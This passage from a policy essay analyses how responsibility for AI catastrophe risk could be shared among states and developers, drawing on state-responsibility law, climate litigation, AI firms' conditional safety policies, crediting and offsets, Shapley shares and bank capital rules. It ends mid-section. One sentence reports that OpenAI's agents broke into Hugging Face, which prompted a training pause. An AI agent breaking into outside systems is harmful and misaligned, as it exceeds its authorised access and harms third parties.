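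The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under Article 47, if several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, "the responsibility of each State may be invoked in relation to that act". States with separate AI programmes would normally commit separate acts. Under the commission's commentary, each state's responsibility then depends on its own conduct and obligations, as when several states pollute one river. The commission also found little support in practice for reducing what a state owes because other causes contributed to the damage. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, Albania had to pay Britain's full claim for warships damaged by mines because it had failed to warn of them, although it had not laid them.

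Climate change is a closer parallel because every state contributes to it. In its advisory opinion of July 2025, the court said that a state's failure to protect the climate from emissions, including by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, "may constitute an internationally wrongful act which is attributable to that State". Verfassungsblog's *State Responsibility and the ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025) calls the opinion an important confirmation that the ordinary rules of responsibility apply, and examines how they fit a harm with many contributors and many victims. The court kept the Bosnia case's test for compensation, which requires a sufficiently direct and certain causal link. It accepted that this link is harder to establish for climate change than for local pollution, and left it to be judged case by case.

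National courts have heard the replaceability argument most directly from sellers of fossil fuels, who say that somebody else would produce the coal or oil if they did not. In 2017 an American federal appeals court considered four coal leases in the Powder River Basin. The government had assumed that other mines would replace all of the coal if it refused the leases. The court called this "contrary to basic supply and demand principles", because less supply would raise prices and lead some buyers to switch to other fuels. In *Gloucester Resources* (2019), an Australian court refused permission for a coal mine and held that an unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable because a "hypothetical and uncertain alternative development" might also cause it. The American court found fault with the evidence for perfect replacement, but the Australian court's reasoning would apply even if that evidence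 were better.

The Dutch Supreme Court gave the broadest answer in *Urgenda*, also in 2019, when it ordered the government to cut emissions faster. It held that a country must do its part even if its emissions are a small share of the total or other countries are failing to act, because otherwise every country could avoid its part by pointing to the others.

But the argument has also succeeded. In 2021 a district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, including those from the fuels it sells, and said Shell could not rely on the claim that competitors would take its place. In 2024 the court of appeal set the order aside. It found that Shell could comply by no longer reselling other producers' fuels, and that other traders would take over that business with no fall in emissions. It still held that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions. Milieudefensie, the environmental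 group that had sued, appealed to the Supreme Court in 2025.

The coal cases and the Shell appeal differ mostly in how easy replacement is. Opening a mine adds supply, while a trader who stops reselling somebody else's oil leaves the supply unchanged. Training a new frontier AI model is like opening a mine, because few others could do it and they would need time. Hosting a copy of a model that is already free to download is more like reselling oil.

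### Developers that tie their safeguards to their rivals'

AI companies have written versions of the argument into their safety policies. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the total risk depends on many developers, and that if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument matches the careful-leader example but leaves out the race effect.

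The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Two promises to delay depend on competitors, and both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
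- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. It has also set rules for applying the replaceability argument to its own decisions. If it judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own systems are relatively less dangerous, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

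Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that the change was smaller than it looked. A footnote in the first policy had let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic changed the starting point. It used to begin with strict safeguards that it could lower if rivals had weaker ones, and now it begins with looser promises that it will tighten if rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead.

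Under the "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area of dangerous capability if another developer releases a system with such capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then announce the change, ensure that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even in ordinary decisions, OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk that other companies' models already pose.

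OpenAI's clause is closer to the claim of zero effect, because it applies only after a rival has already released something dangerous. Anthropic's reasoning covers rivals who are still catching up, so it depends more on forecasts. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after it appeared. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework as a whole doesn't commit the company to any particular precaution. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026), so the clause may be changed or dropped.

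Governments reason the same way. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked the American vice president, JD Vance, whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

But developers can slow down alone for a short time. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not make this conditional on what its competitors did. A developer with a lead of several months can pause for two weeks and stay ahead, so the episode is evidence that a developer would spend part of a lead on safety, but it is weak evidence about whether any company or state would give up its lead.

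### Whether comparison lowers the standard for everyone

The best case for these policies starts with their honesty. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they would rather it say so openly than make a promise it would break. They also think the old escape clause gave Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Anthropic itself had complained that it had a reason not to announce that it had reached a capability threshold, because reaching one could trigger a very expensive duty. Under the new policy, it can report that the danger is high and carry on, which at least informs the public. A conditional promise can also raise standards. Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works substantially better and costs no more.

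Williams and Freund acknowledge that a pause would have been a convincing sign that a leading company thought the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments to act. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report and then justifying a release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

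If each developer measures the risk it adds against the current level, the total can rise even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose five developers each have a clause like OpenAI's, and each considers a half-point increase in the overall percentage risk too small to be meaningful. After a sixth company makes a careless release, the first of the five relaxes its safeguards enough to add half a point. The second takes this slightly higher risk as its baseline and does the same. Once all five have done this, they have added 2.5 points without breaking their policies. The requirement to stay more protective than the careless company only keeps their safeguards above that company's standard. Regulators could prevent this drift by measuring every change from the same starting date and counting the changes together.

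Conditional promises can also leave careful developers waiting for each other to stop. Suppose two companies with Anthropic's policy are level with each other, and neither can show that its most capable models are safe. The first promise to delay doesn't apply because neither company has a lead, and the second doesn't apply because neither has a competitor with strong safety measures. The policy would let both continue, although each would have stopped to improve its safeguards if the other had already done so. Two states with the same policy would be in the same position, and neither could solve the problem by making its own calculations more carefully. They would need an agreement to begin their delays on the same day, and inspectors who could tell each state that the other had stopped.

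## Crediting states for reducing risk

A state can lower the risk from other states' programmes as well as its own, for instance by publishing a method that makes everyone's systems safer. Without a reward, states may do too little of this. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety is a public good, so each state is tempted to leave the work to others. A treaty could pay states for their contributions or grant them offsets, which let a state exceed its own limit in return for a reduction elsewhere.

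### What could earn credit

| Contribution | What inspectors could measure | What the measurement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | Money and computing power spent, methods that other developers adopt | Whether the risk falls, and whether the methods also raise capability |
| Evaluation institutes | Models tested before release, flaws that developers then fix | Whether developers would have found the flaws themselves |
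| Verification technology | The cost of an inspection, how often a test team can cheat it | Its value if no treaty ever uses it |
| Help to other states | How well the recipient's security resists attack before and after | Whether the help also makes the recipient more capable |
| Restraint | Chips left idle, releases delayed | Whether a rival takes up the work |

None of these measurements is in percentage points of risk, and for research, converting them is mostly guesswork. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the monthly chance of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would halve this chance in 2.9 months, but that figure comes from fitting a model to one group's judgements.

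Verification technology is easier to value, at least in theory, because an agreement can last longer when checking is cheaper. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development together. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could advance faster each month, and deterring cheating takes more and more monitoring. In the main example, both countries have reason to keep the pause until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out the pause from the start. The numbers are illustrative, but extra months of restraint are a unit of credit that negotiators could understand.

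Help to a rival has a precedent from the Cold War. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. According to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, this was possible partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. (A leader may also share knowledge to buy a laggard's restraint, a bargain that Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, find can sometimes reduce risk.)

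Restraint may be the simplest contribution to measure because inspectors can count chips, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls the computing power used for training a "very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommends it only as a first filter for deciding which systems need closer scrutiny. Restraint by one state can even raise the world's risk. In Gan's model of two countries, a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance if the follower keeps racing. This happens because the ceiling slows the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability.

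### What a reduction is worth

The value of a reduction depends on how national risks combine. This table shows the total risk in the three-state example after three different changes. In the last two, one state's risk falls by four points.

| Risk function | Total now | B cuts from 6% to 3% | A pays B to cut from 6% to 2% | A cuts from 10% to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20% | 17% | 16% | 16% |
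| Independent risks | 18.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% | 15.2% |
| Worst performer | 10% | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Leader-determined | 7.6% | 6.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% |

When B halves its own risk, the total falls by 3 points if the risks are summed and by 2.6 points if they are independent. Under the worst-performer function, the total doesn't fall at all, because A's 10% still sets it. (B's Shapley share would fall from 2.33 points to 1, but the combined shares of A and C would rise by the same amount.) B's work could still lower the total later. If A eventually cut its own risk to 3%, the total would be 4%, rather than the 6% it would have been if B had done nothing. A treaty could pay B at that point, but B would have to wait for A to act, which B doesn't control.

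Offsets are attractive because they let states cut risk wherever it is cheapest. Suppose a four-point cut would cost A $4 billion and B $1 billion. If the states' risks are summed, A can pay B to make the cut, and the world gets the same reduction for $3 billion less. Under the worst-performer function, the same deal leaves the total at 10%, whereas a cut by A would lower it to 6%. The treaty's accounts would show a four-point cut in either case.

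An exchange rate could fix some trades. In the leader-determined case, a point of B's risk counts for 0.6 of a point of A's, because B is less likely to be first. To match A's four-point cut, B would have to cut 6.7 points, which is more than its entire risk. Under the worst-performer function, the total stays at 10% as long as A does, so no exchange rate works. But if B had a duty to cut four points and paid A to make the cut instead, the total would fall to 6%. A treaty could therefore let states buy reductions only from states whose own risk is higher than the buyer's.

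Trading is safer when the danger depends on the total amount of activity. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which countries would cap their total production of computing power and robots and auction permits that could be traded freely. If the danger appears at 60 units, a cap of 59 removes it however the states divide the permits. But if some developers are more careless than others, the most careless may also bid the most.

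### Baselines, additionality and double counting

Every credit depends on a baseline, the risk there would have been without the project. A reduction is additional if it would not have happened anyway. Double counting occurs when two states claim the same reduction. Suppose state A pays state B to cut its contribution to the risk from 6% to 4%. If A uses those two percentage points to avoid a cut of its own and B also reports them as progress towards its target, the accounts show a reduction of four points when the actual reduction is two.

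The Kyoto Protocol had a rule against two countries counting the same emissions cut. Under its Joint Implementation mechanism, a country with an emissions target could earn credits from projects that cut emissions and transfer those credits to another country (Davis 2015, *Joint Implementation has undermined global climate ambition, study finds*). For every credit it issued, the host country had to cancel one of the allowances that made up its own target. In theory the rule also guarded against exaggeration, since a host that issued credits for cuts that never happened would have to make up the difference with real ones.

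In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) judged that about three quarters of Joint Implementation credits were unlikely to represent additional reductions. Using them may have made global emissions about 600 million tonnes higher than if the countries had met their targets at home. The main flaw was in the targets. Kollmuss and colleagues explain that several host countries had targets well above what they would have emitted anyway, so they could cancel allowances at no cost. Of the six largest project types, they found high overall integrity in only one, the destruction of nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants. They also criticised leaving oversight to the host country alone.

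An AI treaty could repeat this mistake by setting a state's limit above its existing risk. Suppose it limits B's risk to 4% and C's to 6%, when B's risk is already 6% and C's is 4%. C can sell two percentage points of its limit to B without reducing its own risk, and B can then stay at 6%. Both states comply without making anyone safer.

If baselines grow with the industry, a state can also earn credit while its risk rises. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which proposes tradable allowances to make AI more efficient, notes that credit programmes, unlike caps, put no limit on the total. In the three-state example, each unit of activity adds 0.2 percentage points of risk. If that rate is the baseline, and B lowers its rate to 0.15 while doubling its activity to 60 units, its risk rises from 6% to 9%. B still earns three points of credit, because the baseline for 60 units is 12%.

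The chance to earn credits can also encourage the harm itself. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examines Russian chemical plants that may have produced more waste gas because they could earn credits for destroying it. A government could similarly announce a reckless AI project in the hope that others would pay to have it cancelled. This would be hard to catch because the baseline and the result are both estimates for AI, whereas inspectors can meter the gas leaving a factory.

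### Safety work that may raise the risk

Some contributions meant to reduce risk could increase it, because people may respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, as a driver with better brakes might go faster. Suppose A publishes a method that halves the danger of any given AI system. If B keeps building the same systems, its own risk falls from 6% to 3%. If B uses the method to justify deploying systems that would be two and a half times as dangerous as its current ones without the method, its risk rises to 7.5%.

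Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may be a real case. It makes models more reliable, and *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that this may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would. Bucknall and colleagues use it as an example of safety research that also improves performance. If a state had invented the technique, there would have been reasonable arguments both for giving that state a large credit and for penalizing it.

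In Stafford and colleagues' model of this trade-off between safety and performance, making a technology safer can tempt states to deploy it early, but once it is safe enough, every further improvement lowers the overall risk. This threshold is lower when the states are more hostile, because hostile states are willing to use their most powerful systems even when these are fairly dangerous, so making the systems safer adds little temptation. Shared safety research may therefore be more reliably useful between enemies than between mild competitors.

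GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore a case in which researchers find a cheap way to control many advanced systems and share it with every company and government. A related post, *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, concludes that technical research alone may not be enough, because the outcome also depends on how people deploy and govern AI.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. Let d be the yearly growth in profits when both firms race, and λ the yearly risk of disaster from racing, expressed as a constant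 rate. If the firms start level, at the limit of safety knowledge, both are at least as well off keeping pace with it as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g) × d

If racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety advances half as fast as capability can, the risk must be at least 10% a year for mutual restraint to be stable. If safety advances 80% as fast, a risk of 4% is enough, because firms that wait for safety give up less growth. Faster safety research therefore makes mutual restraint stable in more cases and racing stable in fewer, but racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

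The models probably disagree because they assume different rewards. Stafford and colleagues' race ends when somebody wins, so better safety makes gambling on victory less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits for as long as they avoid disaster, which makes going slowly more valuable. States competing for military dominance are closer to the first case, although Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Until someone settles the disagreement, a treaty would do better to credit shared safety research mainly among states whose capabilities it also limits. Gan's joint pause does this, and safety research that both countries carry out and verify extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

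### Research that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues look for areas of research where cooperation is less likely to backfire. They consider four dangers: the work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage. They judge two areas to be less challenging than the others:

- Verification mechanisms confirm claims that someone has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used. Most of this research teaches a rival little about building better systems. A rival could hide a flaw that let it fake compliance, but developing the technology in the open and paying people to find flaws would make this harder.
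- Shared protocols mostly write down what all sides already know. Examples include a common definition of an AI incident and standards for protecting model weights. The main danger is that states will use the negotiations to promote their own industries.

Infrastructure and evaluations are more difficult cases. A shared computing cluster for safety experiments could also train dangerous systems. Evaluators need ways to bring out a model's full abilities, and these can also improve the model. For example, telling models to "think step by step" makes them better at many tasks. Tests of hacking ability may also require secret information. Bucknall and colleagues don't think states should avoid these areas altogether, and they see less danger in narrower projects, such as making test results more reliable.

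The ranking doesn't include estimates of each area's benefits, so it helps identify what a treaty could safely credit but gives little guidance on how much credit to give. Verification research is both safe to credit and beneficial, if Gan's example is even roughly right about the value of cheaper monitoring.

### Paying for inputs, paying for results, or allowing no offset

A treaty can pay states for inputs, such as money, researchers or computing power. Inspectors can count these without agreeing on a risk function, and the payments can support research for years before it shows results. Developers and researchers have already expressed targets as inputs. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling superintelligence, and a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for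 at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

However, the effort a state puts into safety is a poor measure of how much it reduces risk. Gan points out that safety research is hard to tell from capability research, so a state could relabel existing work as safety research. Returns may also diminish. In the model of a joint pause, Gan assumes that quadrupling the share of computing power used for safety makes knowledge grow only 1.5 times as fast. The same effort can also reduce risk by more in some situations than in others. In the paper on allocation, one programme of extra safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a dangerous scenario and from 25% to 14% in a milder one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that even subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably promote safety unless these developers are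 much more safety-conscious than their competitors.

Paying for verified results avoids the relabelling problem. A common fund could offer a prize for an inspection device that repeatedly detects hidden chips, or pay a state once outside testers have failed to steal a model from its laboratories. States could look for the cheapest method. But the fund could pay only for results that testers can check, and they cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe directly. Developers might also learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Judging by Joint Implementation, the state receiving the money should not choose the testers.

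Under a no-offset rule, a state can earn money for helping others but must still meet its own limit. This forgoes some savings. In the earlier example, A would have to spend $4 billion on its own cut even if the risks were additive and B could have made the same cut for $1 billion. States would also have less reason to help each other. But the rule protects against bad trades under the worst-performer function, and against bad measurements under any function. Suppose A buys four points from B and, as with the Kyoto credits, three quarters of the reduction isn't real. With an offset, A stays at 10% and B falls only to 5%, so the sum is recorded as 16% but is actually 19%. If A must also make its own cut to 6%, the actual sum is 15%.

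It seems better to start without offsets, because a mistaken offset adds danger while a mistaken payment wastes money, and reductions in AI risk are much harder to measure than tonnes of gas. A rule against offsets would still allow payment for both inputs and results, such as grants for early research and prizes for inspection devices that work. If negotiators later wanted to allow some offsets, they could start with reductions in the risk that model weights are stolen. Each country's risk of theft is roughly independent of the others, so the risks are nearly additive while they are small, and testers can measure a laboratory's security by trying to break in.

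## Setting duties when the right model of risk is unknown

The case for allowing offsets depends on the risk function, as do most other duties a treaty could set. Nobody can yet say with confidence which function is right, even for a single hazard. The survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier showed that experts also disagree about how great the danger is.

Experts who disagree about the overall danger can still agree on each state's share of it. If one expert puts the own risks of A, B and C at 10%, 6% and 4%, and another puts them at 1%, 0.6% and 0.4%, both will calculate the same percentage shares as long as they both use the sum or both use the worst-performer function. If they disagree about which function to use, their percentages will differ.

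### Averaging over several models

Suppose the negotiators' advisers think there is a 40% chance that the sum is right, a 30% chance for the worst-performer function and a 30% chance for the threshold at 45 units. They can multiply a state's Shapley share under each function by that function's weight and add the results. For A, this gives

0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 6.33 + 0.3 × 6.67 = 7.9 points

| | Sum (40%) | Worst performer (30%) | Threshold at 45 units (30%) | Weighted average |
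|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 20 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Shapley shares of A, B, C | 10, 6, 4 | 6.33, 2.33, 1.33 | 6.67, 1.67, 1.67 | 7.9, 3.6, 2.5 |
| Marginal contributions of A, B, C | 10, 6, 4 | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 5.2, 2.4, 1.6 |

The averaged Shapley shares sum to the averaged total because the method is linear. *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2010) recommends this kind of averaging for banks. Economists disagree, for instance, on whether banking crises start mainly with bad loans or with banks losing their funding. A regulator could use a model of each and weight the models by how much it trusts them.

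Marginal contributions can also be averaged across the models. A's average, 5.2 points, is the right forecast of how far the expected risk would fall if only A stopped. But the averages sum to 9.2 points, which leaves 4.8 of the 14 points unassigned. Marginal contributions also vary much more between models than Shapley shares do. A's is 10 points in the sum model and zero in the model with a 45-unit threshold. If the threshold were 60 units, A's averaged marginal contribution would rise from 5.2 points to 8.2, while its averaged Shapley share would stay at 7.9.

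Negotiators should know that none of the three functions predicts the average total risk of 14%; each predicts either 20% or 10%. They should also know that functions that predict more risk have more influence on the average. The sum, for example, has 40% of the weight but supplies 8 of the 14 percentage points. This is reasonable if the aim is to divide the expected risk, but it lets an analyst make a favoured model count for more by exaggerating the danger it predicts.

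The weights are also a matter of judgement, and delegates would probably argue for whichever ones suited them. A's percentage share is lowest under the sum, B's under the threshold and C's under the worst-performer function. But whatever weights the negotiators choose for these three functions, A's share of the total will stay between 50% and 67%, B's between 17% and 30%, and C's between 13% and 20%. Publishing those ranges would be more honest than publishing 7.9, 3.6 and 2.5. The ranges also depend on which functions the advisers consider. Including the leader-determined function would raise the top of A's range to about 69%.

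### How bank regulators dealt with a similar problem

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted the banks whose failure would do the most harm to hold extra capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. They needed a way to decide how much extra each bank should hold.

Tarashev and colleagues measured system-wide risk as the average loss in the worst 0.2% of cases and divided it among simulated banks by the Shapley method. In one simulation, three big banks held 40% of the system and five small ones held the rest. Each big bank was 11% larger than a small one but had a 25% larger share of the risk. When 25 small banks held the same 60%, each big bank was more than five times as large as a small one and had about 18 times its share of the risk. Tarashev and colleagues also proved that, under fairly weak conditions, when two banks differ only in size, share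 of the risk rises at least in proportion to size. This is because extreme losses usually involve big banks.

A real bank's share depends on more than its size, though. *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) used data from the end of 2007 on 20 large international institutions. One of the smallest had the fourth-largest share because it was comparatively likely to default. Other economists have adapted the method to threshold risk. *Using Shapley’s asymmetric power index to measure banks’ contributions to systemic risk* (Garratt, Webber and Willison) treats a bank as dangerous if its losses could push the whole system's losses past a critical level.

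The regulators chose a simpler method. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2013), an international standard, scores banks on 12 indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, links to other financial firms, complexity, and how hard the bank's services would be to replace. A bank's score on each indicator is its share of the total for a large sample of banks, multiplied by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of every total scores 300.

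The committee considered using models to estimate each bank's contribution to systemic risk but decided against it because the models were "at a very early stage of development", their results might not be robust, and they might miss some of the ways a bank matters to the financial system. Indicators also let a bank work out its own score from published figures and see how to lower it.

By the 2021 version of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, extra capital starts at a score of 130, and each band covers 100 points. The last column of this table counts the banks in each band in November 2026, from the list in Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026):

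| Score | Extra capital, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

Regulators try to keep the top band empty, as a warning to banks that might grow into it. Banks' placements seem fairly stable. *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) reports that only two of the 29 banks changed band that year.

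Simple indicators still cause problems. The committee capped the category for hard-to-replace services after finding that it affected some banks' scores more than intended. Bands also create sudden steps in capital requirements. A bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets needs an extra €5 billion of capital if its score rises from 229 to 230.

Supervisors can override a score, but only in exceptional cases. The Basel Committee demands stronger evidence when a bank's home supervisor asks for a lower requirement or foreign supervisors ask for a higher one. An AI treaty could copy this rule, since governments would be similarly tempted to ask for lighter duties for their own developers and heavier ones for their rivals'.

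### Where states differ from banks

The bank scores measure how much harm a failure would do and, by design, exclude how likely it is. AI catastrophe calls for almost the opposite, because the harm would be worldwide whichever state caused it, and states differ mainly in how likely they are to cause it. A treaty that scored programmes only by size would give a small programme a low score even if it was careless.

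Shared weaknesses can also affect bank risk and AI risk in opposite directions. A banking crisis usually requires large losses at several banks, so the system is more dangerous if one shock can bring down many of them. When Tarashev and colleagues made half of the banks in one simulation much more sensitive to common shocks, the average loss in the worst cases rose from 4.0 to 6.8 cents per dollar. But if one failed AI programme is enough to cause a catastrophe, shared causes of failure lower the total risk, provided each programme's own risk stays the same. An analyst who applied the bank model to AI unchanged would then get the direction of the effect wrong.

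The bank scores are also relative. If A, B and C all tripled their computing power, they would still have 50%, 30% and 20% of the total, and their scores would not change. The committee had planned to fix the totals for three years at a time to give banks a stable target, but it dropped the plan because of exchange rates and the large jumps that each update could cause. An AI treaty would need at least one absolute limit, because its purpose is to lower the total risk.

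### Four forms of duty

Negotiators could also choose duties that depend less on exact shares. Each of these four forms suits a different risk function:

| Form of duty | Risk function that justifies it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts or payments in proportion to a state's share | Sum, or independent risks while they are small | Requires an agreed share |
| Tiers that get stricter with capability | Leader-determined | Light duties for a less capable but careless state |
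| One safety floor for all | Worst performer | No limit on total activity |
| Strict limits on any state able to cause a catastrophe alone | A threshold that one programme can cross | Several smaller programmes may cross it together |

A safety floor is a minimum standard of care, which in effect caps each state's own risk. The next table compares a 4% cap with a rule that every state cut its own risk by 40%. Both reduce the total by 8 percentage points if the risks are summed.

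| | Own risks of A, B and C | Sum | Worst performer | Leader-determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 10%, 6%, 4% | 20% | 10% | 7.6% |
| Every state cuts by 40% | 6%, 3.6%, 2.4% | 12% | 6% | 4.6% |
| No state above 4% | 4%, 4%, 4% | 12% | 4% | 4% |

The floor does as well as the proportional cut under the sum and better under the other two functions, because it concentrates effort on the riskiest state. To apply it, inspectors don't need to calculate anyone's share. They can't measure whether a state's own risk is 4%, so in practice the floor would be a list of requirements, such as outside testing before a release and security good enough to stop professional thieves.

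A floor may cost more than necessary, but duties based on shares are not reliably cheaper. Tarashev and colleagues compared ways of bringing the risk of a simulated banking system down to the same level. When the banks differed only in their sensitivity to common shocks, making them all equally safe took capital worth 4% of assets, while equalising their Shapley shares took 3.8%, close to the minimum of 3.78%. In a system where the large banks were less sensitive than the small ones, equal safety took less capital than equal shares (4.4% compared with 4.6%), and the minimum was 4.3%.

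Tiers by capability are the easiest of the four to build from existing proposals. In Belfield's scheme, a developer planning a training run above a certain amount of computing power would have to notify its government. Over time, the requirements would expand to include assessing the risks in advance and perhaps getting approval. He uses computing power as a stand-in for capability because developers often find out what a system can do only after training it. Tiers suit loss of control better than misuse, because the danger of misuse may come from a developer a few months behind the leaders.

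Strict limits need the most care. At the 45-unit threshold, A can cause a catastrophe alone, so a treaty might limit it to 44 units. That removes the danger only if a single programme has to reach 45 units, as it might if the danger came from one very large system. If combined activity matters, B and C's 50 units would still be enough for a catastrophe, so the treaty needs a cap on the total.

While the right model of risk is unknown, the best starting point seems to be a minimum safety standard for every state with an advanced programme, and a cap on total computing power in case there is a threshold. Averaged Shapley shares could then be used to divide the costs of inspection, since an error of a few percentage points in those shares would not endanger anyone.

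### The significant quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, already bases some of its work on a set amount of nuclear material, called a "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses during manufacture. By comparison, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

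The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month if the material could go almost directly into a weapon, and within a year if it would need further enrichment. A country with very little nuclear material can have most of the routine requirements suspended. These rules don't require an estimate of how much each country adds to the risk of nuclear war, so diplomats could agree on them without agreeing on each country's share of that risk.

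The amounts are still open to dispute. In 1995, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that skilled designers could make a bomb with far less plutonium than the agency assumes.

An AI treaty could set a similar amount of computing power, and inspectors could count chips much as they weigh plutonium. But the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mostly on physics, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, so a limit meant to mark the point of danger would have to fall over time. Belfield describes thresholds that governments intend to raise so that they still cover only the few most advanced systems. A treaty would have to state which of these purposes its threshold served, and it might need a separate threshold for each.

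### Signs of a bad measure

Negotiators can test a proposed measure on invented cases before they sign anything. Three results should worry them:

- False precision. If A's own risk were 8% instead of 10%, its averaged Shapley share would fall from 7.9 points to 6.5, and nobody can estimate own risks that closely. Tarashev and colleagues advise policymakers not to rely too heavily on exact figures and suggest sorting institutions into a few bands.
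- Shares that jump. Marginal contributions jump when the assumed threshold moves, as A's did above. Shapley shares can be unstable too. Bernardi, Maruotti and Petrella (2018), in *Multivariate Markov-Switching models and tail risk interdependence*, applied the method to five large American banks and found that their shares changed dramatically during crises, in both size and order. Some of that change was probably real, but a state could hardly plan around duties that moved so much.
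- Rewards for dividing a programme. In the simulations where small banks held 60% of the system, their joint share of the risk fell from 57% to 32% when there were 25 of them instead of five. The total risk hardly changed, falling only from 9.8 to 9.2 cents per dollar, so most of what the small banks shed went to the big ones.

The Basel Committee avoids the last problem by scoring a banking group as a single unit, however many subsidiaries it has. A treaty would avoid it too if it counted AI programmes under common control as one.

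## Deciding which states a treaty needs

Whatever duties a treaty sets, they bind only the states that join it. Suppose B and C join and stop their AI programmes, while A stays out and carries on. The table gives the total risk for this membership and two others:

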